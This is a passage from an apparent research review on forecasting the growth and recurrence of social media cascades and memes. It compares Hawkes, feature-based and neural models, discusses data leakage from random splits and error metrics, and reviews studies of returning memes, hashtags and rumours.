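Several recent studies use self-exciting models mainly to explain how people share. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) adds daily rhythms to a Hawkes process. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) uses one to separate views by people who find the content themselves from views that result from sharing. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) fits a Hawkes process to users who repeatedly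 share the same conspiracy theory. The process fit the gaps between their shares much better than models in which past shares have no effect, and the branching number was below 1. However, a good fit to past shares is weaker evidence than a good forecast, and shares can also cluster because users are reacting to the same news. Neural versions of these models learn from data how past events affect the rate, and they are often scored on how well they predict the time of the next event instead of the final count.

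Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, cite SEISMIC but use decision trees. They observed tweets about disputed claims for 30 minutes, then forecast the logarithm of the number of retweets still to come. R² was 0.307 with only the early retweet count, and 0.323 when they added two measures of how evenly the early retweets were spread over time and over the levels of the cascade. The additions reduced the average error by 2.4%, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 0.4% increase to a 5.2% reduction. They did not test a Hawkes model on the same tweets, so we don't know whether using exact times and follower counts would have improved the forecasts.

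## Do neural networks forecast better than simpler models?

Feature-based forecasts require researchers to choose what to measure, and Hawkes models require them to specify how one share leads to others. A neural network can learn both from past cascades. It converts the record of who shared an item, from whom and when into a list of numbers, then uses that list to forecast growth. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to bring its forecasts closer to the actual growth.

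### From a cascade to a forecast

*DeepCas* (2016) was an early attempt to replace hand-chosen features in this way. It sampled paths through the sharing network and treated them like sentences in a document. *DeepHawkes* (2017) also used the times of shares, and its parts resemble those of a Hawkes process.

Suppose Ana posts a picture, Ben and Cleo share her post, and Dev shares Ben's. The cascade has four paths: Ana; Ana to Ben; Ana to Cleo; and Ana to Ben to Dev. The version of DeepHawkes that Sahu and colleagues tested makes a forecast in four steps.

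1. It represents each user by 50 numbers, which training adjusts until they are useful for forecasting.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, goes through the users in each path and produces 32 numbers that summarise the path. The order of the users affects the result.
3. The model sorts the paths into ten groups by how recently the last person in the path shared the item. It multiplies each path's summary by a weight learned for that group.
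4. It combines the weighted summaries into one description of the cascade, which a small final network converts into a forecast.

The recency weights serve as a memory kernel, and the numbers for each user can capture influence that a follower count misses. Ben appears in two of the four paths, so his influence also counts towards Dev's share. Unlike a Hawkes model, DeepHawkes has no formula linking these quantities to future growth, so it has to learn the link from past cascades. It also learns little about users who rarely appear in the training data.

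### What later models add

CasCN (2019) replaces the paths with a series of snapshots of the growing tree. CasFlow (2021) adds a wider network of who has shared from whom in other cascades, and represents parts of the cascade as probability distributions to allow for uncertainty. CTCP (2023) keeps a description of every user and cascade and updates it with each share, so activity in one cascade can affect the forecast for another.

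A basic recurrent network changes its internal state only when a share arrives, so it treats a gap of a minute and a gap of an hour alike unless it receives the times separately. A neural differential equation lets the state change between shares as well. Zhu and colleagues use the form

dh/dt = f(t, h) between shares, and h(tⱼ) = g(h′(tⱼ), sⱼ) when share j arrives.

Here h is the state, h′ is its value just before the share, sⱼ describes the person sharing, and f and g are neural networks. The state keeps changing after the last observed share until the window closes, so a long silence can lower the forecast.

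Several recent models also generate the future growth curve. *CasFT* (2024) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. *Modeling Trend Dynamics with Variational Neural ODEs for Information Popularity Prediction* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced VNOIP, which processes the observed shares forwards and backwards before generating the curve.

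*Physics-Informed Neural Network with Adaptive Clustering Learning Mechanism for Information Popularity Prediction* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the network towards an S-shaped curve, and reports improvements of more than 12%. The curve fits the average growth in each of the paper's three datasets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But an average can be smooth even when individual cascades grow in bursts, and a single S-shaped curve can't represent a cascade that levels off and then grows again.

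Other researchers start with a model already trained on other data. *AutoCas* (2025) converts a cascade into a sequence that a large language model can process, and adapts the model to continue that sequence. TFM4POP, from Zhu and colleagues (August 2026), uses TabPFN, a tabular foundation model trained on artificial tables.

In TFM4POP, each cascade is a row in a table. On the Twitter data, 21 columns hold ordinary measurements, such as the poster's follower count, the number of shares so far and the typical gap between them. Other columns hold compressed descriptions of the text, pictures and sharing network. For past cascades, TabPFN also receives the eventual growth, and it compares a new row with these to estimate the missing value. A neural differential equation adds information about the sequence of shares. To adapt TabPFN to real cascades, the researchers adjust only about one in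 10,000 of its parameters. During training, they keep each cascade's outcome out of the comparison table so the model can't copy it.

### Measuring the error

Most of these studies report mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE). If ΔPᵢ is the number of shares still to come for cascade i, ΔP̂ᵢ is the forecast and M is the number of cascades, then

MSLE = (1/M) Σ [log₂(ΔPᵢ + 1) − log₂(ΔP̂ᵢ + 1)]².

Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Here is the calculation for three cascades.

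| Actual further shares | Forecast | Logarithms after adding 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 31 | 6 and 5 | 1 |
| 1,023 | 255 | 10 and 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 and 2 | 4 |

The MSLE is 9/3, or 3. Its square root is 1.73, so the forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about 2^1.73, or 3.3. A lower MSLE is better, and an MSLE of 1 corresponds to a factor of two.

The second forecast missed 768 shares and the third was only three too high, yet they have the same squared logarithmic error. A moderator would care far more about the second. Most cascades are small, so a model can get a good MSLE while forecasting the rare large ones badly. *CasGCN* (2020) found that all the methods it tested became less accurate when the data included only larger cascades.

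MSLE also depends on the data and the horizon. For example, two tests of CasFlow on Twitter data used different cascades and time periods, and its MSLE was 4.78 in one (by Wang and colleagues) and 1.68 in the other (by Zhu and colleagues).

### Comparisons with simpler models

*On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!* (2024) expresses the usual view that deep learning outperforms both hand-chosen features and models of the spreading process. *Hierarchical Information Enhancement Network for Cascade Prediction in Social Networks* (2024), for example, reports that SEISMIC did worse than neural models on Weibo posts and physics citations. But SEISMIC is a weak baseline, because it is not trained on the final sizes of past cascades as neural models are, and Mishra and colleagues' Hawkes model had already outperformed it.

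The results against models that use chosen features are less one-sided. In the *CasGCN* comparison, DeepCas beat a feature-based model on citations but lost to it on Weibo. Zhu and colleagues gave chosen features to a linear model and a small two-layer network. They tested on Twitter and on EventCas, a new set of 33,455 Weibo posts about 148 news events. The table shows the MSLE.

| Model | Twitter, after 1 hour | EventCas, after 30 minutes |
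|---|---|---|
| Linear model with chosen features | 1.64 | 5.32 |
| Small network with chosen features | 1.45 | 3.90 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| CasCN | 1.47 | 5.21 |
| CasFlow | 1.68 | 3.78 |
| CTCP | 1.60 | 3.95 |
| AutoCas | 1.46 | 3.45 |
| CasDo (neural differential equation) | 1.36 | 3.01 |
| CasFT | 1.36 | 3.08 |
| MMCas (cascade, text, pictures and profiles) | 1.26 | 3.01 |
| TFM4POP | 1.24 | 2.75 |

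The small network beat DeepHawkes, CasCN and CTCP on both datasets, and CasFlow on Twitter, but the best newer models beat it. TFM4POP reduced the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to 2.2 on Twitter and from 3.9 to 3.2 on EventCas. TFM4POP's lead over MMCas on Twitter was smaller than the variation between its own training runs, but its lead on EventCas was larger.

Most of TFM4POP's advantage seems to come from TabPFN. When Zhu and colleagues replaced TabPFN with an ordinary network of similar size, given the same inputs, the error (MSLE) rose by 15% on Twitter and 71% on EventCas. Replacing the differential equation with a simpler recurrent update raised the error by less than 0.5% on either dataset. Removing the sequence of shares made little difference on Twitter but raised the error by 28% on EventCas. So the order and timing of shares can matter a lot, even if a more elaborate way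 of representing the gaps between them adds almost nothing. Each version was trained only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Sahu and colleagues' benchmark of June 2026 also included a small network. Its inputs were the features of the opening post, the average features of the replies so far, and details such as the time of posting. Its R², averaged over all datasets and windows, was higher than those of DeepHawkes, DeepCas and the snapshot model CasSeqGCN for all six measures of popularity.

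However, the small network used information about text and authors that the other three lacked. The averages also include forecasts made before anyone had replied, when a model of the cascade has almost no data. The table shows R² for the final size of a conversation, using the longest observation window for each community.

| Model | Bluesky, 20 minutes | r/AMA, 1 hour | r/Gaming, 90 minutes | r/Futurology, 3 hours |
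|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CasSeqGCN | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Graph-LSTM | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| MMG-PopNet | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Once there were enough replies to show a pattern, CasSeqGCN matched or beat the small network without using any text. Graph-LSTM, which combines text, timing and the reply tree, did even better. The structure of a conversation therefore contains information about its growth that an average over the replies loses.

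MMG-PopNet, the researchers' own model, adds the author's followers, the time of posting and any picture in the opening post. Part of its lead over Graph-LSTM came from a better method of representing text. When the researchers gave Graph-LSTM the same method, the gap between the two models' average errors in predicting conversation size shrank by about 70%. For identifying the highest-scoring opening posts, the average AUC was 0.75 for the small network, 0.81 for Graph-LSTM and 0.83 for MMG-PopNet.

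Sahu and colleagues also gave the observed Bluesky conversations to language models. MMG-PopNet was more accurate than these models on every measure, whether they were given no examples, four past conversations with similar opening posts, or further training on the task. The examples helped most when there were few replies, and further training helped most with longer windows.

### How random splits can leak information

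All these comparisons depend on how researchers divide cascades between training and testing. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released October 2025) points out that most papers divide them at random. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use 70% of cascades for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing, and do not say that the test cascades came later.

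Suppose two posts about the same football match appear on Tuesday evening, and a random split puts one in the training data and the other in the test data. The model can learn from the first post's later growth that interest in the match lasted all week, which a forecaster on Tuesday evening could not have known. This leakage can happen even if the model never receives the test post's own future shares.

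Peng and colleagues compare three ways of testing.

- **Random split.** Each cascade has its own clock, which starts when someone posts the item. The model observes an initial period and forecasts growth over a later one. Training and test cascades may come from the same dates.
- **Time-ordered split.** The researchers divide the calendar into four consecutive windows of equal length. The model trains by observing activity in the first window and forecasting growth in the second. In the final test, it observes the third window and forecasts growth in the fourth. The step between these, from the second window to the third, is for choosing settings.
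- **Time-ordered split with new users.** This keeps the same windows but allows no user to appear in both the training data and the test.

CasTemp's developers tested their comparatively small neural model and six others on Twitter hashtags, Weibo posts, citations of physics papers, and a new dataset called Taoke. Taoke records how people promoted products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao over four days in August 2025, and how many purchases followed. CasTemp summarises the latest shares of an item and of other items that the same people have shared, giving more weight to recent activity.

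The largest change was on the physics citations, where the windows were five years long. The table shows the MSLE.

| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split | Time-ordered, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.058 | 2.659 | 1.838 |
| CasTemp | 1.066 | 1.924 | 1.391 |
| CasCN | 1.192 | 2.496 | 2.688 |
| CTCP | 1.356 | 2.802 | 1.832 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.431 | 2.524 | 2.343 |
| VNOIP | 1.740 | 2.399 | 1.496 |
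| CasDo | 2.081 | 4.839 | 4.733 |

Every model did worse under the time-ordered split than under the random split. CasFlow fell from first place to fifth as its error rose by 151%, and CasTemp moved into first. A researcher who used only the random split would have chosen CasFlow and expected its forecasts for a later period to be far more accurate than they were.

### How much of the change was leakage?

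Peng and colleagues describe the lower errors under the random split as inflated performance, but some of the extra error under the time-ordered split could come from a change in the task. The model observes every cascade from its beginning under the random split, whereas under the time-ordered split it may observe an old paper in the middle of its life and have to forecast the next five years of citations.

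Users who appear in both the training and test data don't explain the change. In the citation data, this overlap was 7% under the random split and 18% under the time-ordered one. When the researchers removed all shared users, six of the seven models became more accurate. Removing these users takes away useful information and should have made forecasting harder, so the remaining cascades were probably easier to forecast.

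On the other three datasets, splitting the data by time had no consistent effect. Under the time-ordered split, six of the seven models did slightly better on Twitter, and four did slightly better on each of Weibo and Taoke. CasTemp came first on all three datasets under every split, although the order of the other models changed. The citation result is good evidence that a random split can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show that all published scores are inflated to the same extent.

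DeepHawkes was less accurate in the test with new users. On Twitter, its MSLE rose from 1.27 under the ordinary time-ordered split to 2.09 when none of the test users had appeared in training, while CasFlow's fell from 1.24 to 1.13. DeepHawkes relies on what it has learned about particular users, so it is a poor choice for a platform where many of the users sharing content are new.

Peng and colleagues also ran the models on 1,000 artificial cascades, and included a small ordinary neural network. In one version, the test cascades spread like the training cascades, and in the other they spread differently. Under the random split, all eight models were much more accurate when the test cascades spread differently, whereas in a sound test they should be less accurate. Under the time-ordered split, CasFlow and CasDo did worse than the small network in both versions, and VNOIP did worse in one.

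After the researchers corrected the split, the small network rose from last to fifth of eight on the familiar pattern but fell from first to sixth on the unfamiliar one. They conclude that its position improved markedly, but that is true only of the familiar pattern. DeepHawkes, CTCP and CasTemp beat it on both patterns after the correction. More complex models were not always more accurate, but some neural models kept their advantage. The tests on real data included neither the small network nor a Hawkes model, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the neural models beat simpler methods there.

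### Which improvements hold up?

New models continue to appear, including *CasHyper* (2026) in November, and their developers usually report an improvement over earlier ones. If these improvements were reliable, different research groups should rank the same models in roughly the same order. The table compares the MSLE of three models in Wang and colleagues' tests and in Peng and colleagues' random-split tests.

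| Model | Weibo, Wang and colleagues | Weibo, Peng and colleagues | Citations, Wang and colleagues | Citations, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 2.34 | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| CasDo | 2.18 | 2.93 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| VNOIP | 2.14 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |

Both newer models beat CasFlow in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in Peng and colleagues' tests CasFlow won easily and CasDo came last of the seven models on all four datasets. The two groups selected cascades differently, so their scores need not match, but a dependable improvement should still appear despite such differences. The reductions in MSLE that Wang and colleagues reported compared with the next-best model were mostly below 8%, far smaller than the disagreements between the two groups' results.

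One possible reason is that researchers tend to tune their own models more carefully than their competitors'. Peng and colleagues ran the older models with their published settings, which other researchers had chosen for other data, and stopped any run after 48 hours. They examined CasTemp's settings on Taoke, where CasTemp could also use details such as a product's price and the promoter's commission. Its MSLE there was 0.80, compared with 2.29 for the next-best model. The extra information and the settings may explain that lead as much as the model's design does. On Twitter, where CasTemp had no such details, its MSLE was 1.17, only slightly better than the next-best model's 1.19.

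CasTemp's speed is a more convincing advantage. It trained in under a minute on each of the four datasets, while the fastest of the other models took between 23 minutes and almost two hours. A platform could retrain it many times a day as users' interests change. Since CasTemp was at least as accurate as the larger models under the time-ordered split, a platform has little reason to use them without evidence that they forecast better on its own later data.

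TFM4POP has the strongest evidence of a recent advance over chosen features, because Zhu and colleagues compared it directly with a small network and showed that replacing TabPFN removed much of the benefit. But they do not report whether their test posts came later than their training posts. This matters especially for EventCas, where TFM4POP had its largest advantage, because the dataset averages 226 posts per news event. If the researchers split it at random, nearly every test post would have had training posts about the same event. TabPFN, which compares a new case with similar past ones, could then have used the eventual growth of those training posts in its predictions.

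## Does popular content come back, and can its return be forecast?

Hawkes models and neural networks mostly forecast how a current spell of sharing will continue, but many memes have another spell weeks or months later. In 2016, Cheng and colleagues found that 40% of popular image memes that began on Facebook in 2014 had come back by the end of 2014. They also tried to forecast these returns.

### What counts as a return

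The data covered all of 2014 and contained about 5 billion reshares of 100 million photos. The researchers sorted these photos into about 76,000 groups of near-identical pictures and treated each group as one meme. These memes were very popular, with an average of about 66,000 shares and 1,300 copies each.

For each meme, they added up the shares of all copies on each day and looked for peaks. Their rule has three parts:

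- A peak must have at least ten shares in a day, and at least twice the meme's average number of shares per day.
- No day in the week before or the week after may have more shares.
- Between two neighbouring peaks, daily shares must fall below half the height of the lower one.

A meme recurs if it has two or more peaks. Here is an invented meme with a record of 30 days.

| Days | Shares on each day |
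|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4, 30, 60, 35, 20, 24, 10, 5, 2, 1 |
| 11 to 20 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 8, 25 |
| 21 to 30 | 18, 9, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12, 0 |

The meme has 270 shares in total, or nine per day, so a peak needs at least 18. Day 3, with 60 shares, is a peak. Day 6 has enough shares, with 24, but doesn't count because it comes three days after a higher day. Day 20 has 25 shares and no higher day within a week, so it is also a peak. Shares fell to zero between days 3 and 20, so the two peaks are separate and the meme has returned. Day 29 has no higher day within a week either, but it isn't a peak because it has only 12 shares.

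Jang, Song and Kim (2021) applied the same rule to Tumblr in *On the Virality of Animated GIFs on Tumblr*, and they found where each burst starts and ends by counting the days of unbroken rise and fall around its peak. By that method, the first burst of our meme runs from day 1 to day 5 and has 149 shares, and the second runs from day 18 to day 24 and has 66. The second burst is 0.44 times the size of the first, above the Facebook median of 0.28. The peaks are 17 days apart, longer than the median wait of 14 days.

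Later events can change these answers, because the rule uses the average over the whole record. Suppose the meme had received 300 shares on day 29 instead of 12. The average would rise to 18.6 per day and the minimum for a peak to about 37, so day 20 would no longer count as a peak. The first return would be on day 29, and the wait would be 26 days instead of 17. A forecaster on day 27 could not have known which answer would be right.

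### Which memes came back

The 40% figure covers only memes that began in 2014. If a meme was already circulating on 1 January, its first recorded burst might itself have been a return. The percentage would probably be higher over a longer period, since a meme that first became popular in December had only a few weeks to come back.

The memes had 2.3 bursts on average. Since 60% of them had no more than one, those that returned must have averaged more than four. The average wait of 32 days was more than twice the median, because a minority of memes took months to return. The rule excluded any revival within a week of the first peak.

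Moderately popular memes returned most often. The rate of recurrence rose with the size of the first burst up to a point and then fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rise to the meme's appeal, since a picture that few people want to share is unlikely to have even one burst. They attribute the fall to very large first bursts reaching most of the people who would have been interested.

The burst rule may explain part of the fall. Suppose one meme gets 10,000 shares in its first burst and another gets a million, and each is tracked for 365 days. The first burst alone brings their daily averages to 27 and 2,740 shares, so a second peak would need at least 55 shares in a day for the smaller meme and 5,480 for the larger. A return that peaked at 1,000 shares in a day would count only for the smaller meme.

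Diversity had a similar effect to popularity. The researchers measured how widely the people in the first burst were spread over different countries, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of people from country i. Entropy is 0 if everyone is from the same country, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 2 if they are split equally among four. Memes with moderate diversity had the most bursts, both for countries and for the mix of men and women. One plausible reason is that a meme confined to one group has limited appeal outside it, while a meme that has already spread everywhere has few new groups to reach.

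Returning memes also had their shares spread over more copies than other memes did. New copies tended to appear when sharing was high (a correlation of 0.66), but this doesn't establish that new copies cause bursts, because people are also more likely to upload a picture when it is popular again. About 75% of copies could be traced to an earlier copy through friendships between users. Many people had probably seen the meme, saved it and posted it themselves.

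New uploads can't explain every return, because 18% of individual copies also had more than one burst. A copy may be shared again when someone finds it on an old page, or when it reaches a group of friends who haven't seen it. A meme's successive bursts tended to occur in different parts of the social network.

### How a meme can run out of people and still return

Cheng and colleagues tested their explanation by simulating an epidemic on a real social network. In such a model, people are susceptible until a friend exposes them to the meme. They may then pass it on for a while before they lose interest and can't catch it again. The simulation reproduced the main pattern in the data, which is that memes with intermediate appeal recur the most.

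The structure of the network is important here, because the simplest epidemic model doesn't allow a substantial return. Suppose everyone is equally likely to pass the meme to everyone else, and each person who shares it passes it to R₀ others on average while nobody has seen it yet. If a proportion z of the population eventually shares the meme, each person receives it R₀z times on average, and the chance of never receiving it is e^(−R₀z). This gives

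z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

After the burst, only a proportion 1 − z of the population is still susceptible, so someone who posts a new copy will pass it to R₀(1 − z) new people on average.

| R₀ | Proportion reached by the first burst | People reached per sharer of a new copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.63 |
| 3.0 | 94% | 0.18 |

Every value in the last column is below 1, so a new copy would start only a small cascade, even for the meme that 69% of people have not yet shared. The first burst ends because too few susceptible people are left to sustain it, and the same shortage prevents a second burst.

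Now suppose the population consists of two communities of a million people each, with very few friendships between them, and R₀ is 1.5 in both. The first burst reaches about 583,000 people in one community and almost nobody in the other. Almost everyone in the second community is still susceptible, so a copy posted there a month later can set off a second burst as large as the first. A less appealing meme, with an R₀ below 1, would not have a large burst in either community. A much more appealing one would probably spread to the second community during the first burst, and the two bursts would merge into one.

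*Twin Peaks, a Model for Recurring Cascades* (Almanza, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2021) supports this idea with a proof that a standard model of spreading can produce repeated peaks if the network is sufficiently clustered, meaning that it contains groups with many connections inside them and few between them. The paper also reproduces recurrence in simulations on several social networks. A return therefore doesn't require news coverage, an anniversary or a change in people's tastes. Outside events can also revive a meme, however, so the result doesn't show how many of the returns on Facebook happened this way.

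### Forecasting from the first burst

For their forecasts, the researchers used only measurements of a meme's first burst. These fell into four groups:

- **Timing and size**, such as how many shares the burst had and how quickly it rose and fell.
- **The people involved**, such as the mix of countries and genders.
- **The network**, meaning how the people who shared the meme were connected.
- **Copies**, such as how many there were and how the shares were divided among them.

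They tested the forecasts on image memes and separately on video memes. The table shows the AUC for each question.

| Question | Image memes | Video memes |
|---|---|---|
| Will it return? | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Will the second burst be relatively large? | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Will the wait be longer than the median? | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Timing was the hardest thing to forecast for both image and video memes. Whether a second burst would occur was easier to forecast than its relative size for images, but harder for videos. The high score for forecasting whether image memes would return therefore does not generalize to all content, even on Facebook.

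The last two questions applied only to memes that did return, so someone forecasting after the first burst would have to combine the answers. A forecast of a relatively large second burst is correct only if the meme returns and that burst is large enough.

The score of 0.89 came from a random forest, while logistic regression scored only 0.78 with the same measurements. Recurrence rises and then falls with popularity, which helps explain this large difference. Logistic regression gives each measurement one weight, so its predicted chance of recurrence can only rise or only fall as the first burst gets larger. The decision trees in a random forest can split memes by size more than once and separate the middle group from both extremes. Suppose 300 memes returned as follows.

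| Size of first burst | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 60 | 40 |
| Large | 20 | 80 |

Scoring these memes by size gives an AUC of 0.5, whether larger bursts get higher or lower scores. Giving medium bursts a high score and all others a low one raises the AUC to 0.70. Size is informative, but a score that only rises or only falls with size can't use that information. A researcher could correct this in logistic regression by adding a separate variable for medium-sized bursts. The random forest finds such patterns without an added variable. It also finds combinations, such as a level of diversity that matters only for memes with many copies.

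Cheng and colleagues also made forecasts for individual copies. The AUC for predicting whether a copy would return was 0.88, almost the same as for whole memes, so forecasting a return doesn't depend on tracking every copy. The AUC for timing was 0.68, higher than for whole memes. On the bell-curve interpretation, the average scores of copies with short and long waits were 0.66 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.29 for whole memes. New uploads may partly explain this difference, since they can revive a meme at any time but don't count as a return of the old copy.

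### How far the 2016 scores apply

The study included only very popular memes. Most ordinary uploads never have a first burst under the rule, so the 40% rate doesn't cover them. We also don't know whether the forecasts would separate returning from non-returning pictures equally well if the first bursts were much smaller.

Slightly fewer than half of the memes in the study returned, so testing on equal numbers of returning and non-returning memes came close to the real proportions. Less popular content returns much less often, so if a platform applied the forecasts to it, a much larger share of the predicted returns would be false alarms.

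The researchers also used cross-validation instead of training on earlier memes and testing on later ones, so leakage between memes on the same topic, such as Halloween, may have raised the scores. Testing on later memes would have been difficult with only one year of data, because researchers have to observe each meme for several months after its first burst.

Finally, all the data came from Facebook in 2014, when pictures spread mainly through friends and followers. On a platform that recommends old posts to strangers, a change in the recommendation system could revive a post without a new upload or a link between groups of friends, so the first burst might be less useful for predicting its return.

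### Returns on other platforms

Researchers have since found recurrence on several other platforms, although the studies described here measure returns without trying to forecast them.

Jang and colleagues examined 417 million posts with pictures or videos from the blogging site Tumblr, dated March to September 2016. They recorded reblogs, Tumblr's equivalent of shares, until December. They loosened the burst rule to require at least seven reblogs in a day instead of ten, and no day with more reblogs within five days instead of seven.

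| Type of post | Average number of peaks | Recurrence | Days between first and second peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 0.30 | 24% | 29 |
| Animated GIFs | 0.50 | 36% | 28 |
| Videos | 0.38 | 30% | 33 |

The recurrence rates can't refer to all posts. If 24% of all photos had at least two peaks, the average number of peaks would be at least 0.48, but it was 0.30. The percentages probably refer to posts that had at least one peak. They also describe individual posts, so the closest Facebook figure is the 18% of copies that returned, not the 40% of memes. The looser rule may explain some of the difference from the 18%. The waits of about a month are close to Facebook's average of 32 days.

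Posts with more reblogs from people who didn't follow the blog also had more peaks. This fits the idea that memes return by reaching new parts of the network, but larger cascades naturally have more reblogs of every kind. GIFs had many more reblogs from non-followers than photos did, but the share of reblogs that came from non-followers was no larger for GIFs.

Jang and colleagues used the first peak to predict whether a post's structural virality, the average distance between the people in its cascade, would reach the median. For GIFs, accuracy was 85% with information about the first peak, compared with 69% using the content, text and author. For videos, the first peak helped very little. The GIF result is less impressive than it seems, because the reblogs in the first peak are part of the cascade whose shape the model is predicting.

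New copies don't always bring a new burst. Chowdhury and Chang (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, studied AI-generated Instagram videos of footballers in the style of Japanese animation. Half of the 1,548 videos they checked shared material with at least one other video. These videos formed 124 groups. In the 96 groups with enough dates to measure, the median time between the first and last posts was 1.3 days, although 20 groups were still gaining posts more than a week after the first.

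The second post in a group typically got 29% as many views as the first, after adjusting for the number of followers and the time since posting. Third and later posts typically got 14% as many as the first. Some of the decline may come from differences between the accounts, and the first post in the data may not have been the original. Even so, most of these repeats look more like the end of one burst than the start of another. A forecaster who treated every new upload as a sign of a return would raise many false alarms.

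### When the content is only partly the same

Memes are fairly easy to follow because software can match near-identical pictures. Hashtags are harder because the same words may refer to different things. In *"Born in Rome" or "Sleeping Beauty"*, Cui and Kertész (2022) traced 10,144 hashtags that reached Weibo's list of the 50 most popular searches in the summer of 2020. They found several cases where people used an old hashtag for a new event, which they call "rebirth".

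One hashtag about Typhoon Maysak first appeared on 21 August, when weather forecasters thought a typhoon might be on its way. Posts using it soon stopped, then resumed on 28 August when the typhoon formed, and the hashtag reached the list the next day. Another hashtag, about three new COVID-19 cases in the city of Dalian, appeared on 23 July and became popular on 2 August, after the city reported three more. A new event caused the return in both cases, though a count of posts would show only the return. A forecaster could not have predicted the later COVID-19 cases from any measurement of the first few posts.

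Cui and Kertész separated these cases from "Sleeping Beauties", hashtags that took between 31 hours and five days to reach the list. They set the upper limit at five days because rebirths became more common after longer waits. About two thirds of the 571 Sleeping Beauties grew in steps, with several waves of attention separated by quieter periods. These hashtags were becoming popular for the first time, so attention can come in waves even before the first large success.

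Rumours raise the opposite problem because their wording changes while the claim stays much the same. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19*, grouped 114,124 suspicious messages that users of the messaging app LINE in Taiwan had sent to a fact-checking service. One message warned people not to go outside. Users reported it 2,119 times over three and a half months, with peaks on 22 February, 16 March, 2 April and 6 April 2020.

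The message changed as it spread. The advice in early versions was to wait until the Lantern Festival in February, and the date changed in later ones. The supposed source was at first a well-known Chinese doctor, but from 1 April it was the head of Taiwan's epidemic command centre. The highest peak, 205 reports, came on 2 April. Taiwan's health ministry announced the same day that the message was false, but there were another 166 reports on 6 April, just after a long holiday weekend when crowds had filled tourist sites.

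The Facebook rule would treat the two April peaks as one burst, because they were only four days apart. A researcher studying whether the ministry's announcement worked would want to keep them separate. The data also count reports to fact-checkers, which may rise because more people are suspicious of a message, even if no more people are sharing it.

A false claim can also return by moving to another region. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) gives the example of a claim that alkaline food could eliminate the coronavirus. Fact-checkers debunked it first in Europe and later in Asia, South America and North America. This resembles the way memes move between separate parts of a network, although the dates are for the fact-checks, not the sharing.

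### Do false claims return more often?

In *The diffusion of misinformation on social media*, Shin, Jian and colleagues (2018) followed 17 popular political rumours on Twitter. The false ones came back repeatedly, often in more extreme wording, while the true ones did not. Seventeen rumours are too few to establish a general difference, and a true rumour may stop circulating as a rumour because news outlets confirm it. If the difference did hold generally, a rumour's return would be a useful warning that it might be false.

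More recent evidence suggests that ordinary topics come back too, not only false claims. In *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness*, Rushing, Anderson and colleagues (2026) collected up to 50 YouTube videos on each of 37 topics, including 19 debunked claims. They divided the record into 90-day periods and counted a return whenever a topic became active again after at least two inactive periods. All 19 debunked claims returned at least twice, and the claim that fluoride poisons drinking water returned 13 times. Among the ordinary topics, Super Bowl halftime shows returned eight times, solar eclipses seven times, and the Harlem Shake, a long-faded dance craze, five times.

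The way the researchers collected the videos makes some of these returns hard to interpret. The fluoride videos covered 19.7 years, or about 80 periods, but there were at most 50 videos, so at least 30 periods had to be empty however much interest there was in the subject. The researchers also dated likes and comments by when a video was published, because YouTube doesn't show when people reacted to it. Renewed interest in an old video would therefore not appear as a return.

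To check their method, Rushing and colleagues used daily views of the Wikipedia articles on the same 37 topics from 2015 to 2026. They raised the threshold for activity because people read these articles all the time. Weeks that their method marked as a return were 10.7 times more likely than a random week to contain the start of a burst, as identified by a standard detection method. But their method found only 20% of these starts. The topics that returned most on YouTube also only weakly matched those that returned most on Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that claims about returns should rest, where possible, on records of when people viewed or shared something.

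## When is a high AUC not enough to act on?

Cheng and colleagues forecast whether Facebook memes would return. Their forecasts had an AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 82%, on a sample in which half the memes returned. If a platform used a forecaster this good to decide which fading rumours its fact-checkers should prepare for, it would need to know how many of the predicted returns would happen, which it couldn't work out from either figure.

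### The same forecaster at different base rates

Suppose the forecaster correctly classifies 82% of the items that will return and 82% of those that won't. The table shows the results for 10,000 items.

| Items that return | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision (alarms that are correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,100 | 900 | 82% |
| 40% | 3,280 | 1,080 | 75% |
| 5% | 410 | 1,710 | 19% |
| 1% | 82 | 1,782 | 4% |

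If π is the base rate, h the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

AUC is the same in every row because it does not depend on the base rate. As *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out, many false alarms may raise the false-positive rate only slightly when negative cases are common. In the bottom row, another 99 false alarms would outnumber all the correct alarms, but the false-positive rate would rise only from 18% to 19%.

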